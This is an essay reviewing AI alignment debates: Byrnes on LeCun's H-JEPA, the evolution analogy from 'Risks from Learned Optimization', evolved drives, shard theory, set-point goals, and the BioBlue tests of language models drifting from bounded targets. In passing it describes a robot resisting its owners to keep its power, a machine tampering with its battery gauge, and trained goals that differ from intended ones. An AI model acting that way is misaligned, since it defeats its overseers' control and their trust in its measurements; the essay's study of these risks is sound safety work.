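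LeCun could reject this version, and Byrnes invites him to write down a better one. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply from another writer, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might deal with the objections. It also argues that the design is worth studying even if nobody builds it, as practice in finding flaws in safety proposals that AI systems write. Byrnes accepts that some solution exists, since most people have drives that make them care about others, but he objects that nobody understands those drives well enough to program them.

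Language models may suggest that the problem is easier than this. A model asked to remove the memory leaks from a file will usually do so without deleting all the code, although an empty file has no leaks. Byrnes replies that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and that people don't normally delete their work to fix it. He doesn't expect a machine that learns mainly from rewards to have the same common sense. That is plausible for a machine that never imitates anyone, but developers already train language models by imitation first and with rewards afterwards. Experiments are needed to find out how much common sense survives the second stage.

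### Is evolution a warning or a model?

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, uses human evolution as a warning about training. Evolution selected brains for reproductive fitness, but the resulting people use sweeteners and contraception. Training might likewise select a network for doing what its designers want, yet produce one with a different goal that happened to lead to the same behaviour during training.

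In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that the analogy with evolution compares the wrong things. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.) The analogy assumes that an automatic search will design the intelligent program, that people won't understand how the program learns, and that it will then work without further help from the search. Byrnes doubts that all three will be true. He expects engineers to write the learning method and the reward function themselves. Their code would then correspond to the genome, and training to a single lifetime.

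He points out that people who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of flying machines. People also designed all the well-known learning methods. Automatic search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning methods rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run, so testing millions of them would take an enormous amount of computation.

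Language models have weakened this argument since Byrnes made it, around the time of GPT-3. A model can use a correction later in the same conversation, though no engineer wrote the method it uses to do so. Byrnes mentions that GPT-3 learns in a limited sense, but he doesn't think this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence.

The comparison affects where engineers should look for mistakes. Hubinger treats a drive such as a sweet tooth as an accidental product of the search. In Byrnes's version, engineers write the drives, and must worry about both choosing the wrong ones and which goals the machine learns from them. He doesn't claim that his version is safer, and expects serious problems in either case.

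The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller focuses more on what evolution got right. Most animals behave in ways that spread their genes, even though genes are far slower and simpler than the brains they build. People might be similarly slow and simple compared with a very advanced AI, so Miller suggests that engineers study how evolution keeps behaviour aligned with genes. He thinks it works because animals have many specialised drives, such as those for avoiding predators, choosing food and finding mates, and that a single general goal would fail.

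Many insects die before they see their young, so they can't learn from their offspring which mates to choose. They need inherited preferences that work as soon as they are adults. The inherited drive for sex likewise doesn't depend on whether offspring follow, which is why people can satisfy it while using contraception.

Today's animals descend from the few whose drives worked, and Miller estimates that quadrillions of others died with drives that didn't. He thinks people can't count on getting drives right in their first few attempts. Byrnes objects that evolution solves easy and hard problems alike by trial and error, so the number of failures doesn't show how hard the problem would be for an engineer. That seems right, but Miller's point about survivors still holds, because the success of living animals doesn't show that a newly invented drive is likely to work.

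In their shard theory, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope propose that people's values grow out of crude rewards through experience. A child who gets biscuits from her grandmother may come to care about the visits, and still want them when there are no biscuits. Miller criticises the theory for treating the mind as close to a blank slate. Byrnes agrees with him that the rewards aren't crude, and roughly guesses that a program describing the human hypothalamus fairly completely would take a few thousand lines.

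Heroin would be intensely rewarding to almost anyone, but most people who haven't tried it don't want to, and many take care to avoid it. So people don't simply learn to want whatever would reward them most. Engineers may need to consider what a machine experiences early in training as carefully as its reward function. But people who try heroin can become addicted, so values learned from experience may not last once a learner finds a more direct way to its reward.

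### Goals with a limit

Some researchers think goals are safer if they have a set point, as hunger does. In the standard example of a goal without one, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If its goal were to make a hundred, it could stop once it had made them.

Suppose a machine collects two things, and its designer wants about 5 of each. The table compares three reward functions. One is the sum of the amounts, another is the sum of their square roots, and the last is the negative of the sum of their squared distances from a set point of 5.

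| Amounts | Sum | Sum of square roots | Set points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.2 | −50 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 | −9,050 |

The machine has no reason to balance the two under the plain sum, but it does with the square roots, because each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Having 100 of one and none of the other still earns more than having 5 of each, so diminishing returns don't set a limit. Only the set points make an excess worse than the right amount.

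Set points can't solve every problem described so far, because they limit how much of something a machine seeks but not how hard it tries to secure it, and they don't ensure that it measures the right thing. A battery has a maximum charge, yet the robot at risk of losing its power supply still had a reason to resist its owners. A machine designed to have exactly a hundred paperclips might keep recounting or guarding them to become slightly more certain that it has a hundred. And if a robot can tamper with its battery gauge, it can meet its set point without charging the battery.

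In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could pursue limited and balanced goals. They gave two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, four tasks described in plain text. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt, and could see everything that had happened so far.

In the simplest task, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and both mostly succeeded. In another task, they harvested food from a stock that grew back more slowly when less was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. GPT-4o mini let the stock recover but then took too little, and in one run it kept harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation even when the stock was full.

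Both models had more trouble keeping two quantities near a target of 100. They could raise either one by consuming something, but if one was too high they could only wait for it to fall. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near 100 for about 40 steps, then continued adding to the second, which ended 227 above its target. GPT-4o mini's worst published run went as follows.

| Step | Amount added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
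|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 31 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 44 | 75 | +1 | +871 |
| 99 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The model kept A close to its target throughout these steps, so it hadn't simply stopped following the task.

In the last task, the models divided 10 units between two goals at each step, with diminishing returns from each goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept a reasonable balance at first, but gave everything to the first goal from step 11 and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balance was necessary improved the results, but even with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

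Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble those of a machine that maximises without limit. They suggest several possible causes, including that the models were copying their own recent actions and that training adds different rewards together, which would favour extremes as the plain sum does. The worst run fits the copying explanation well, because from step 31 the amounts went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35. A model that predicts text could continue that series without pursuing a goal.

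The published runs show that such failures happen, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs as illustrations and give no overall failure rate. In some runs, the models succeeded throughout. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The tests also provide little evidence on whether set points make drives safer, because the models had no such drives. They received the targets as instructions, and nothing in the experiment changed how they learned. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models with rewards that have diminishing returns, set points or both, so that balance becomes the best strategy. That would test the idea much more directly, because the limits would shape the model's policy and not just its instructions.
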